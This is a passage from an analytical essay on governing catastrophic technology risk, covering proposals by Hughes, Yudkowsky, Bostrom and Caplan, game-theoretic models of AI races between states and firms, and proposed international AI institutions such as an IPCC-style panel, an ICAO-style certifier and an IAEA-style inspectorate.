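Hughes looked to arms control for a better model. He thought the IAEA had made slight progress by letting countries use nuclear power while investigating those that might be building weapons. But the UN could not put enough pressure on Iraq, Iran or North Korea to make them cooperate fully with inspectors. Neither the United States nor Russia would agree to inspections of its nuclear facilities at any time and place, or give international agencies unrestricted access to laboratories that could do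 biodefence work.

Hughes was wrong to write that in 2001 the Bush administration "withdrew the United States from the BWC". The United States is still a party. In July 2001 the administration rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention, and left the talks on it, which then collapsed. It wanted to protect the secrets of biotechnology companies and of its own biodefence research. The negotiations had also stalled because developing countries wanted help in acquiring biotechnology in return. This changes the lesson, because the ban survived and only the attempt to verify it failed. The episode suggests that states find it much easier to renounce a weapon than to open their laboratories to inspection.

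The regulator Hughes proposed would depend on opening them. Treaties would create agencies that could conduct surveillance within countries and across borders. Violations would trigger penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. The agencies would set laboratory standards, track dangerous materials, and register the machines that make DNA to order. Satellites would look for the heat of escaped nanomachines. Some research would need official review before publication. Hughes could cite both sides of the earlier quarrel on that last point, because in 2005 Joy and Kurzweil had jointly condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome and called for international agreements to limit such releases.

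Hughes's closest precedent for strong enforcement came from international agreements on intellectual property, under which states must investigate and stop domestic firms that violate foreign patents and copyrights, or face sanctions. Governments evidently can accept outside supervision of their companies, but they did so here when powerful industries stood to gain from it. Hughes expected industry and the armed forces to oppose his proposed regulator.

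He thought inspecting a facility was "completely irrelevant" for AI. He believed that a self-willed mind might emerge spontaneously from the internet, so he wanted the networks that fight computer viruses to watch for one. This view has dated badly, because companies deliberately trained the leading AI systems of the 2020s in large data centres, which are much easier to find than a mind scattered across the internet.

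The main difficulty with the proposal is that, by Hughes's own account, states had refused inspections of nuclear and biological sites, and he was asking for more intrusive ones. He admitted that his plan might sound as quixotic as Joy's, but answered that political limits shift unexpectedly, as they did when the Soviet Union collapsed, and that a global popular movement could force governments to act. That makes the regulator possible, but gives little reason to expect that it would exist before the threats did, as Hughes insisted it must.

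### Yudkowsky's choice of a local strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had joined the extropians' mailing list as a teenager, doubted that politics could move fast enough. In 2000 he co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection that Bostrom co-edited, he classified strategies by how many people have to cooperate for them to work.

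A *unanimous* strategy fails if even one person or small group defects. Yudkowsky called such strategies unworkable but noted that people still proposed them. Joy's relinquishment seems to be one, since Joy thought a small group could cause the disaster. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most members of a large group to act, such as most voters in a country or most countries in the UN. It can succeed, but it usually takes decades and a good deal of luck. A *local* strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to complete a particular task.

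Yudkowsky preferred local strategies at the time. He observed that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but still vastly easier than pushing through a global political change. For AI, this meant a small team would work out how to build a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals are reliably good for people, before anyone built a dangerous one. He thought a majoritarian approach would be suitable if the first powerful AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself and many friendly AIs could fend off a few hostile ones, but he did not expect these conditions to hold.

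The classification is useful, but its boundaries depend on the technology. If building a dangerous AI takes rare chips and a huge data centre, a few governments can stop most of the people who might try, and a strategy that looked unanimous becomes majoritarian. The local strategy works only if the small team solves the technical problem in time. Yudkowsky later lost confidence that anyone would, and came to support an international treaty.

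### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom returned to the subject in 2019 with a more general argument. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, but Bostrom thought this was mostly luck, because people cannot uninvent a technology and rarely check beforehand how harmful it might be.

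His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments would have had to control glass, metal and batteries, or watch everyone who had them. Real nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only states and large organisations can produce, but physicists in the 1930s could not have known this in advance.

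The *vulnerable world hypothesis* holds that, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that, in the words quoted in the forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely". Bostrom set the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or an equally bad economic collapse, so it includes disasters well short of extinction. The hypothesis has an escape clause. Civilisation may survive if it leaves what he called the *semi-anarchic default condition*, a state of affairs with these features:

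- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- States have no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom distinguished four ways in which such a world could be vulnerable:

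| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few individuals will cause it | Easy nuclear weapons |
| 2a | Powerful states gain a strong incentive to use destructive force | A nuclear first strike that the attacker could expect to survive |
| 2b | Many actors each gain from doing a little harm, and the sum is ruinous | A climate far more sensitive to emissions |
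| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger that nobody notices in time | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Stopping a lone fanatic and preventing a war between states require different measures, so a world that wanted protection from the whole range would need two new capacities. *Preventive policing* is the ability to intercept almost any individual before he acts. Bostrom illustrated an extreme version in which everyone wears a device around the neck, and software monitors its cameras and microphones and alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. *Global governance* is the ability to reliably settle the most serious disputes between states. AI could fall under several of the types, depending on whether the danger comes from misuse, military rivalry or an accident during development. It would also make the surveillance much cheaper.

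Bostrom described the hypothesis as a reason to build this machinery, to be weighed against the reasons not to. He did not claim that the hypothesis was true, or that the world should build the machinery at once. He considered restricting technology, but thought that a general halt would be extremely harmful and hard to sustain. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a later essay on the hypothesis, pointed out that a retreat to pre-industrial life would mean returning to the conditions of 1750, when the world supported about 800 million people, roughly a tenth of today's population.

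### The danger of a lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan had already made the most developed case against a world authority, in the same 2008 collection as Yudkowsky's chapter. He argued that war destroyed some of the 20th century's totalitarian regimes, while others softened from within when a fanatical leader died and his successors lost their zeal. Comparison with richer, freer countries hastened that loss. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign rivals to fight and there would be no freer countries to compare it with, so with better surveillance, and perhaps longer-lived rulers, it might last indefinitely. Caplan thought an eternity under such a government could be worse than extinction, and he feared that people would use exaggerated warnings of doom to justify it.

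Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate fell to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rose to 25% if only one remained. These are guesses, like Bostrom's 25% for existential disaster, and the two men's estimates cover different periods. Taken together, though, they suggest that merging all countries into one could add about as much risk as it could possibly remove, and that a treaty among existing states would add far less, because the states would remain. Caplan's argument is therefore strong against a world government but much weaker against an agreement to restrict one technology, unless enforcing the agreement requires so much surveillance that its members become police states.

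Hanson raised a related worry in 2018. Firms and nations often decay or make fatal mistakes, and others take their place. If a single world government, however well-meaning, failed in these ways, nothing would be left to replace it.

The law professor Craig Lerner defended the nation-state more directly. In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, Lerner (2018) questioned the assumption that global threats need global governance. He argued that separate and even competing countries have advantages, including political accountability and the safety of having more than one group working on a problem. He also judged nation-states "less likely to threaten humanity’s future than a global sovereign" that had modern technology and a mission to save mankind.

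Lerner was right that the threats differ, but that means decentralisation reduces some risks and increases others. Several independent attempts to deflect an asteroid are better than one, because a single success saves everyone. With a self-spreading pathogen or an uncontrollable AI, one country's failure can harm everyone, so each additional independent project adds to the danger. Accountability has a similar limit, since voters can punish their own government but not a foreign one whose laboratory had an accident.

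Some critics thought that Bostrom had abandoned transhumanism altogether. In 2015 the sociologist Steve Fuller, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which Hughes and Bostrom had founded, called the idea of existential risk "un-transhumanist in spirit". Fuller complained that Bostrom treated risk as a threat to avert and ignored the prospects that a radical upheaval might open up. He also thought a catastrophe was much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. That may well be true, but the smaller chance of losing everyone could still matter, and only survivors can make use of an upheaval. Fuller also overlooked that Bostrom counted permanent stagnation as an existential disaster, and that one of his examples was a government that ended technological progress for good.

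Bostrom mainly conceded the danger of tyranny. He wrote in 2019 that even keeping a system of total control in reserve would be dangerous, because somebody might switch it on. He suggested technical and institutional safeguards, and in 2002 he had endorsed the writer David Brin's proposal that citizens should be able to watch the agencies that watch them. He also argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a singleton could bind itself to enforce a few treaty rules and otherwise leave people alone. It is unclear what would hold it to those limits, since by definition nobody could overrule it.

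### Five points of disagreement

Extropians and advocates of coordination hoped for much the same from technology, including longer lives and greater intelligence. They differed on five questions:

| Question | Extropians | Advocates of coordination |
|---|---|---|
| What is the main danger? | Coercive states, stagnation and death from ageing | Extinction, or permanent loss of humanity's prospects |
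| Can people undo errors? | Usually, by experiment, compensation and repair | Not after an existential disaster |
| Does defence keep pace with attack? | Yes, if open societies stay ahead | Perhaps not, at least for a dangerous interval |
| Who can be trusted with power? | Individuals, firms and competing jurisdictions | International bodies, with safeguards |
| What does delay cost? | The lives of everyone who dies waiting | Much less than a final mistake |

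Whether errors can be corrected matters most, because the extropian case for learning by experiment depends on it. But advocates of coordination have to apply the same test to their own institutions, since a world tyranny that nobody could remove would also be an error that could not be corrected. That is a reason to prefer an authority that its members can leave or dissolve, though such an authority cannot guarantee that no member will build the forbidden technology.

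Whether defence keeps pace is a factual question, and the answer probably differs between technologies. Most of the early debate concerned self-copying nanomachines, which still do not exist. For AI, the answer depends largely on whether people can build safe systems strong enough to contain unsafe ones.

The two sides were closer on trust than they appear in the table. Hughes thought open, democratic societies were best at detecting threats because citizens, unions and journalists can raise the alarm. More had included the open society in his principles in 1998. The local strategy Yudkowsky favoured in 2008 avoids a world government, but a small team with the only superintelligence would have more unchecked power than any UN agency.

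How much harm a delay in new technology would do depends on whose lives count. Bostrom noted in 2002 that about 150,000 people died every day. At that rate, some 550 million people would die during a ten-year delay, though new technology would prevent only some of those deaths. He conceded that, for someone who cares mainly about people now alive, a long enough delay would itself be an existential disaster. For someone who also counts all future generations, even a small reduction in the chance of losing them could outweigh those deaths.

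## Models of an AI race and what coordination changes, 2009 to 2026

A *game-theoretic model* describes a contest by listing the players, the choices open to each, and how much each player values every outcome. To predict what the players will do, theorists usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. Since 2009 several researchers have applied these methods to rivals competing to build powerful AI. They mainly ask when a purely self-interested player would prefer to slow down.

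### How an AI race differs from a nuclear one

Some people who expected superhuman AI argued that regulation would fail because countries would compete to host the research. They compared this to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) examined where that comparison fails. The paper focused on an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines at least as capable as skilled people design better machines so fast that people have no time to deliberate or supervise.

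Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that rivals might want an agreement on AI even more than one on nuclear weapons, partly because losing the race could be much worse. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the latecomers could still deter the leader. But if AI greatly accelerates research, a state a few months behind in AI could be many generations behind in weapons, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely.

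Developing the technology is also dangerous in itself. The Manhattan Project's physicists considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations suggested this was extremely unlikely. There is therefore little historical evidence on whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a real risk of global catastrophe.

An AI agreement would also be harder to check and enforce than a nuclear one. Nuclear bombs require rare materials and large plants, whereas Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers. A state that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might become strong enough to ignore sanctions. They concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but face greater obstacles. On this reasoning, rivals should prefer an agreement if each fears an accident or defeat more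 than it values its own chance of winning, and can detect cheating in time.

### How much safety a racer gives up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned part of this argument into a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

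A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters. When μ is large, teams tend to be far apart in capability and gain little by cutting corners. When μ is close to zero, the race depends on willingness to skip precautions, so no team takes any.

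The model has three levels of information. Teams may know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In the first row, a team that lowers its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n when there are n teams. These two effects balance when s = μ/(en), so safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises.

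More teams increase the risk because each is less likely to win and has less reason to worry about what would happen if it did. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more companies similarly shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

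The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability is cautious because it cannot tell whether taking a risk would decide the race. A team that knows its rival is just behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than knowing one's own capability or everyone's, but knowing everyone's is sometimes safer than knowing only one's own. If e and μ are both 0.5, two teams run a 67% risk when they know both capabilities and a 78% risk when each knows only its own.

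### The two-team case step by step

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − D. The follower's AI would then work with a probability of almost s − D, so overtaking is worth almost s − D to the follower. If the follower accepts defeat, it receives 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, which is worth s(1 − e) on average.

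The follower accepts defeat as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it sets s to D/e, or to 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can choose complete safety. But if the two teams are level, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

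Less hostility between rivals could therefore make them much safer, even without inspections. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that rivals build trust, share discoveries or merge their projects. But they noted that secrecy, which reduces risk in the model, also makes trust and agreements harder to achieve.

The model leaves out some important possibilities. No team can decline to build the AI, and each team chooses its safety level only once. The model also assumes that no team considers a disaster worse than a bitter rival's success, which is odd if the disaster is human extinction.

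### Luck, time and the size of the gap

The leader in this model always wins, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allowed for this in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* by letting the weaker of two states sometimes win. They call a race *decisive* if a small lead almost guarantees victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to win the race. In the limit where the stronger performer always wins, their model gives the same D/e rule.

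The conclusion about information changes when luck helps determine who wins. States that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and feel less pressure, or that they are close and drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect outweighs the second, making openness about capabilities safer than secrecy. Neither is safer than complete ignorance, in which a state knows neither its own prospects nor its rival's.

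They illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own rapidly. When it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. But after the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States revived its delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not test the model.

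*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) added time to models of the race. Two states gradually learn about a technology, and in each period they can wait, deploy a weaker but well-understood version, or deploy the most powerful version they can build. In this model a close race can be safer than an uneven one, which reverses the D/e rule. A state far behind gives up, and a state that has caught up has less reason to take risks. The danger comes from a state that is behind but still close enough to win by cutting corners on safety, particularly if it is very hostile to the leader.

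Safer technology can also make the race more dangerous. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17% per attempt. Slightly above 17%, the state that is behind has reason to hold back. A small technical improvement that lowers the risk from just above this level to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely overall, because both states then deploy their most powerful version. Large improvements still reduce the overall risk. This is a reason to combine safety research with limits on deployment, since the research alone might encourage states to move faster.

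If a frustrated laggard is the main danger, the leader may do better to reward its restraint than to pull further ahead. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as the NPT offers peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounce the bomb. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both sides gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. But when the rewards of supremacy are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is within a certain range.

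### Whether to race at all

A treaty to halt superintelligence gives states a simpler choice, whether to race or hold back. The following game illustrates this choice with invented numbers. Two states each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, and p is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe. If both hold back, each receives 0.6. If only one races, it receives 1 − p on average and the other receives 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and receives 0.5(1 − p) on average.

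| Choices | Payoffs if p = 0.2 | Payoffs if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.6 each | 0.6 each |
| One races | 0.8 for the racer, 0 for the other | 0.4 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 0.4 each | 0.2 each |

If p is below 0.4, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Promises to hold back don't help unless something else changes the payoffs, because each state would break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

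If p is above 0.4, racing alone yields less than 0.6, so each state should do whatever it expects the other to do. Theorists call this an *assurance game* or trust dilemma, and both mutual restraint and mutual racing are equilibria. At p = 0.6, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. At p = 0.8, the threshold falls to 20%.

Verification matters in both games. In the assurance game, it reassures states that already want to comply. In the prisoner's dilemma, it has to make cheating unprofitable, which requires the other state to be able to respond. If p is 0.2 and a state that discovers cheating in time joins the race, the cheater's payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Cheating then has a lower expected payoff than the 0.6 from mutual restraint if the chance of timely discovery is above 50%. A penalty worth more than 0.2 would also be enough.

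The 0.4 threshold comes entirely from the invented payoffs. If restraint were worth 0.9, because states could still profit from safer kinds of AI, the threshold would fall to 0.1. It would also fall if catastrophe were worse than losing the race. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 4%, slightly below the 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment that the median AI researcher gave in the 2023 survey. The game that states face therefore depends on p, on how much they value restraint, and on how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

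### The case that states are in a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game under the assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. Those people expect superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and they assume that states are well informed and care most about survival. If so, a rival that sees an American project nearing success has reason to attack it, even at the risk of war. If the rival can steal the results instead, the American lead disappears. Superintelligence that could defeat every army would also be catastrophic if nobody could control it. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have as much advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

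In their example, each state receives 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it receives 2 and the other receives nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do so. Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They add that rational states would hardly need enforcement, because none would want to build superintelligence if it had even limited trust that the others were not doing so.

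The weak point is the large gap between 10 and 2, numbers Katzke and Futerman chose to illustrate their argument. A government confident that it could control its AI and deter an attack would value racing alone much more highly. Its leaders might also welcome extraordinary power for themselves, however bad that would be for the public. Even so, the argument is a good reply to anyone who calls superintelligence militarily decisive but treats the race as an ordinary contest for advantage, because a prize that large gives rivals a reason to fight over it.

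In these models, a state that fears extinction might still race. Suppose that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. If it cares only about its survival, it will build the superintelligence. An agreement could change that decision by reducing the 20%, even if the technology became no safer.

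Intrusive inspection can reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman take this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think it largely explains why arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman doubt that states could control military AI in general, because it closely resembles civilian AI and will be in use everywhere. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence projects, because they expect the very large data centres to be easy to spot. These projects would be harder to detect if developers learned to train such systems with less computing power or across many scattered sites.

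### Does a worse catastrophe deter racing?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that, contrary to a common belief, even the threat of an extreme disaster need not restrain the racers. If a disaster would harm every player equally no matter who caused it, its size can cancel out when a player compares moving first with letting a rival do so.

In the illustrative game, if a state's rival is certain to race, the state faces the same chance of catastrophe whether or not it races, so the threat of catastrophe gives it no reason to stop. If the rival would hold back, racing creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, and the worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger the reason not to race. Warnings about extinction should therefore have more effect on governments that think they can stop the race than on those that consider it inevitable.

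Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found a further possibility, because in their model a second racer can add to the danger. Two states choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins, and pausing for complete safety. When they are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and a small lead counts for a lot, the formulas give three ranges:

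- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face an assurance game.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state would rather pause even if the other races.

If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. An agreement to share the benefits of AI could therefore help secure a pause by making defeat less damaging. When the states are unequal, in some range the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, so a moratorium might need to restrain the laggard more than the leader.

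Roussel and colleagues also claim that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because public statements, opinion polls and new government institutes suggest growing concern about loss of control. The evidence for this is weaker than the mathematics, since a government can become more worried about catastrophe and still fear losing to its rival more.

Restraint is easier to sustain when firms choose repeatedly than in these single decisions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, uncontrolled racing is no longer an equilibrium, but there is one in which the leader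 stops to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are possible, so the firms could remain in a race that neither wants.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, because a firm can build a larger hidden lead before its rival reacts. Secrecy can instead reduce risk in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), because the teams make only one decision, and knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also respond to a rival's acceleration by speeding up themselves, and that threat helps keep both slow. Parties to an agreement are usually more like these firms, since inspectors report repeatedly and governments can respond. If the agreement collapses, though, what inspectors have revealed about how close the rivals are could make the renewed race more dangerous.

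### What the models leave out

The two-state models treat each country as one rational decision-maker with a single payoff, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments also play strategic games in domestic politics. This simplification hides two problems. An American administration facing an election every four years may prefer a visible lead in AI to a safer outcome after it leaves office. Other countries may hesitate to sign an agreement if they expect the next administration to withdraw.

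Companies develop most frontier AI, but in these models they either stand in for states or compete without governments. In practice, a government that promises restraint must impose it on companies that may lobby against it and may know more about their systems than the regulator does. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that count only their own lost profits in a disaster, and note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find restraint easier. Neither their model nor the two-state models can address critics' common complaint that government limits would mainly protect established companies from competition.

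The models also mostly assume that the players agree about the danger. Suppose state A believes p is 0.2 in the illustrative game, state B believes it is 0.6, and each knows what the other believes. A races whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but it knows A will race, so it races too. By their own estimates, B receives 0.2 instead of the 0.6 it would have received under mutual restraint, and A also does badly, receiving 0.4.

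A penalty or a payment could give A a reason to stop, and so could evidence that persuaded A the danger was greater than it thought. Merely confirming that both states are racing would not help, since each already expects it. Without such incentives or evidence, the government least worried about AI can determine how fast everyone races. Shulman and Armstrong warned in 2011 that the powers with the most optimistic estimates of the risk would be more likely to take the lead.

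## Proposed international institutions, 2023 to 2026

Proposals for international bodies to govern AI multiplied in 2023, partly because people building the technology asked for them. On 22 May three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee work on superintelligence. Eight days later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", signed by dozens of leading AI scientists. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea of an IAEA for AI. *International AI Institutions* covers forty-nine proposals for new bodies.

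In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al.) grouped possible international institutions into four models. Several of its authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such institutions would oversee.

- A *Commission on Frontier AI* would assess the evidence on risks and benefits, much as the IPCC does for climate change.
- An *Advanced AI Governance Organization* would set safety standards, help governments apply them, and perhaps check that they do.
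- A *Frontier AI Collaborative* would buy or build advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it.
- An *AI Safety Project* would bring together researchers and computing power to work on making AI safe.

*International AI Institutions* groups institutions into seven models. It separates bodies that enforce restrictions from those that coordinate policy. It also adds two models to the earlier four, emergency response and political forums such as the G7, where governments agree on norms before anyone drafts binding rules.

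An emergency body would warn governments about a dangerous AI system and coordinate their response. One proposal is modelled on Interpol's "red notices", which alert police forces around the world to wanted people. Another possible precedent is a 1986 convention adopted after Chernobyl that requires states to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board, which could block people from uploading highly dangerous models. Warnings help most when the damage spreads slowly enough to contain, for instance if criminals steal a model and use it for cyberattacks. They would help little if an AI system had already escaped control and nobody could stop it.

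### A scientific panel

In the models of an AI race, the government least worried about the danger can set the pace for everyone. A scientific panel might change that by giving governments a common account of the evidence. It would have no power to stop AI development, so it would reduce existential risk only if governments acted on its findings.

The IPCC, the usual precedent, has 195 member states and runs on their voluntary contributions and the unpaid work of scientists. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote one recent assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. Government representatives review the key documents line by line, but any change must be consistent with the scientists' underlying report. The findings carry political weight because governments have already approved the wording.

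The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the IPCC's assessments appear only every six or seven years, and that a report on AI would be badly out of date after that long. The paper suggests several smaller panels, like the three that advise governments on the ozone layer, along with a running register of new capabilities and a way to send urgent alerts.

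Politics is a harder problem for such a panel than speed. A panel that represents every region and viewpoint may struggle to agree on anything useful without an established scientific discipline to draw on. It also needs companies' cooperation to learn about the latest systems, but if their employees write the reports, the companies gain influence over the evidence used to regulate them. Governments have since set up scientific bodies for AI that face these difficulties in practice.

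### Standards and the certification of countries

A standards body would define safe practice for governments and companies. The usual precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. ICAO sets minimum safety standards and audits governments, not airlines, to see whether they apply them. It leaves most enforcement to its members. If the American aviation regulator finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have related policies, so a country whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

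Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, applied this arrangement to AI. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries, leaving each country's own regulator to deal with its companies. To earn a certificate, a country would have to license three things:

- AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer)
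- the firms that train such models
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 high-end chips

A firm would have to describe its training plans to the regulator in advance, and a data centre could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms.

If a country let its companies train powerful models without a licence, the IAIO would refuse to certify it. Certified countries would then ban imports of any product whose supply chain includes AI from that country, and could also stop selling it advanced chips. Its AI companies would lose most of their foreign customers, which would give the government a reason to regulate them.

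Trade sanctions often fail because each country would rather leave the cost of punishing offenders to others. To prevent this, Trager and colleagues suggest making the import and export bans a condition of certification. A country that didn't enforce the bans against an offender would then risk losing its own certificate, so sanctions would be the default, and countries would have to act together to avoid them. The weakness is that if one big market left, it could set off a chain of departures.

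The plan would be fairly easy for countries to join. A small country without its own AI experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms. Rich countries would not have to let foreign inspectors into their leading laboratories, which would lower the risk of espionage. The board would include countries with and without advanced AI industries, as well as technical experts and civil society. Trager and colleagues hoped that governments could agree on the structure within six months of a global summit, but thought a small group of countries might have to start without the others.

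The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a precedent for starting an international institution with only a few countries. The G7 founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering. The FATF checks whether a country's rules work in practice as well as on paper, and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks tend to avoid countries on its blacklist. The IMF and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards, although a few rich countries had created them. The Carnegie Endowment warns that if rival groups of countries each set AI standards this way, a Western club and a group such as the BRICS could end up with competing rules.

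Aviation is a poor guide in some respects. The great powers all want planes to land safely, but Trager and colleagues admit that these countries' interests in AI diverge. Officials can also turn away a plane, but they may not notice a copied AI model crossing the border. Most importantly, the IAIO would cover only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues chose this limit because they expected the serious risks to appear first in private companies and military arms control to take longer. Certification could therefore stop countries from using lax rules to attract AI companies, but it would do little to restrain a government that wanted superintelligence for its own army and did not plan to sell it.

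Ho and colleagues also worried that international standards take years to negotiate, while a frontier AI model may be outdated and widely available within a year. The Carnegie Endowment adds that AI has so many uses that no one agency could write the rules for all of them. This is a good objection to an ICAO for AI in general, but it matters less for a body that deals only with the largest training runs.

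### An inspectorate and the nuclear analogy

The agency that OpenAI's founders proposed would have more direct powers. It could inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a system, and set how securely they had to guard it. It could address existential risk directly, because it could discover a forbidden project before anyone finished it. But it would need a treaty or other agreement stating what was forbidden, just as the IAEA's powers depend on such treaties.

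Ho and colleagues describe a range of options for inspection. The least intrusive is for countries to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. Next, an international body could audit national regulators, as ICAO does. Detecting and inspecting large data centres is the most intrusive option and the hardest for governments to accept.

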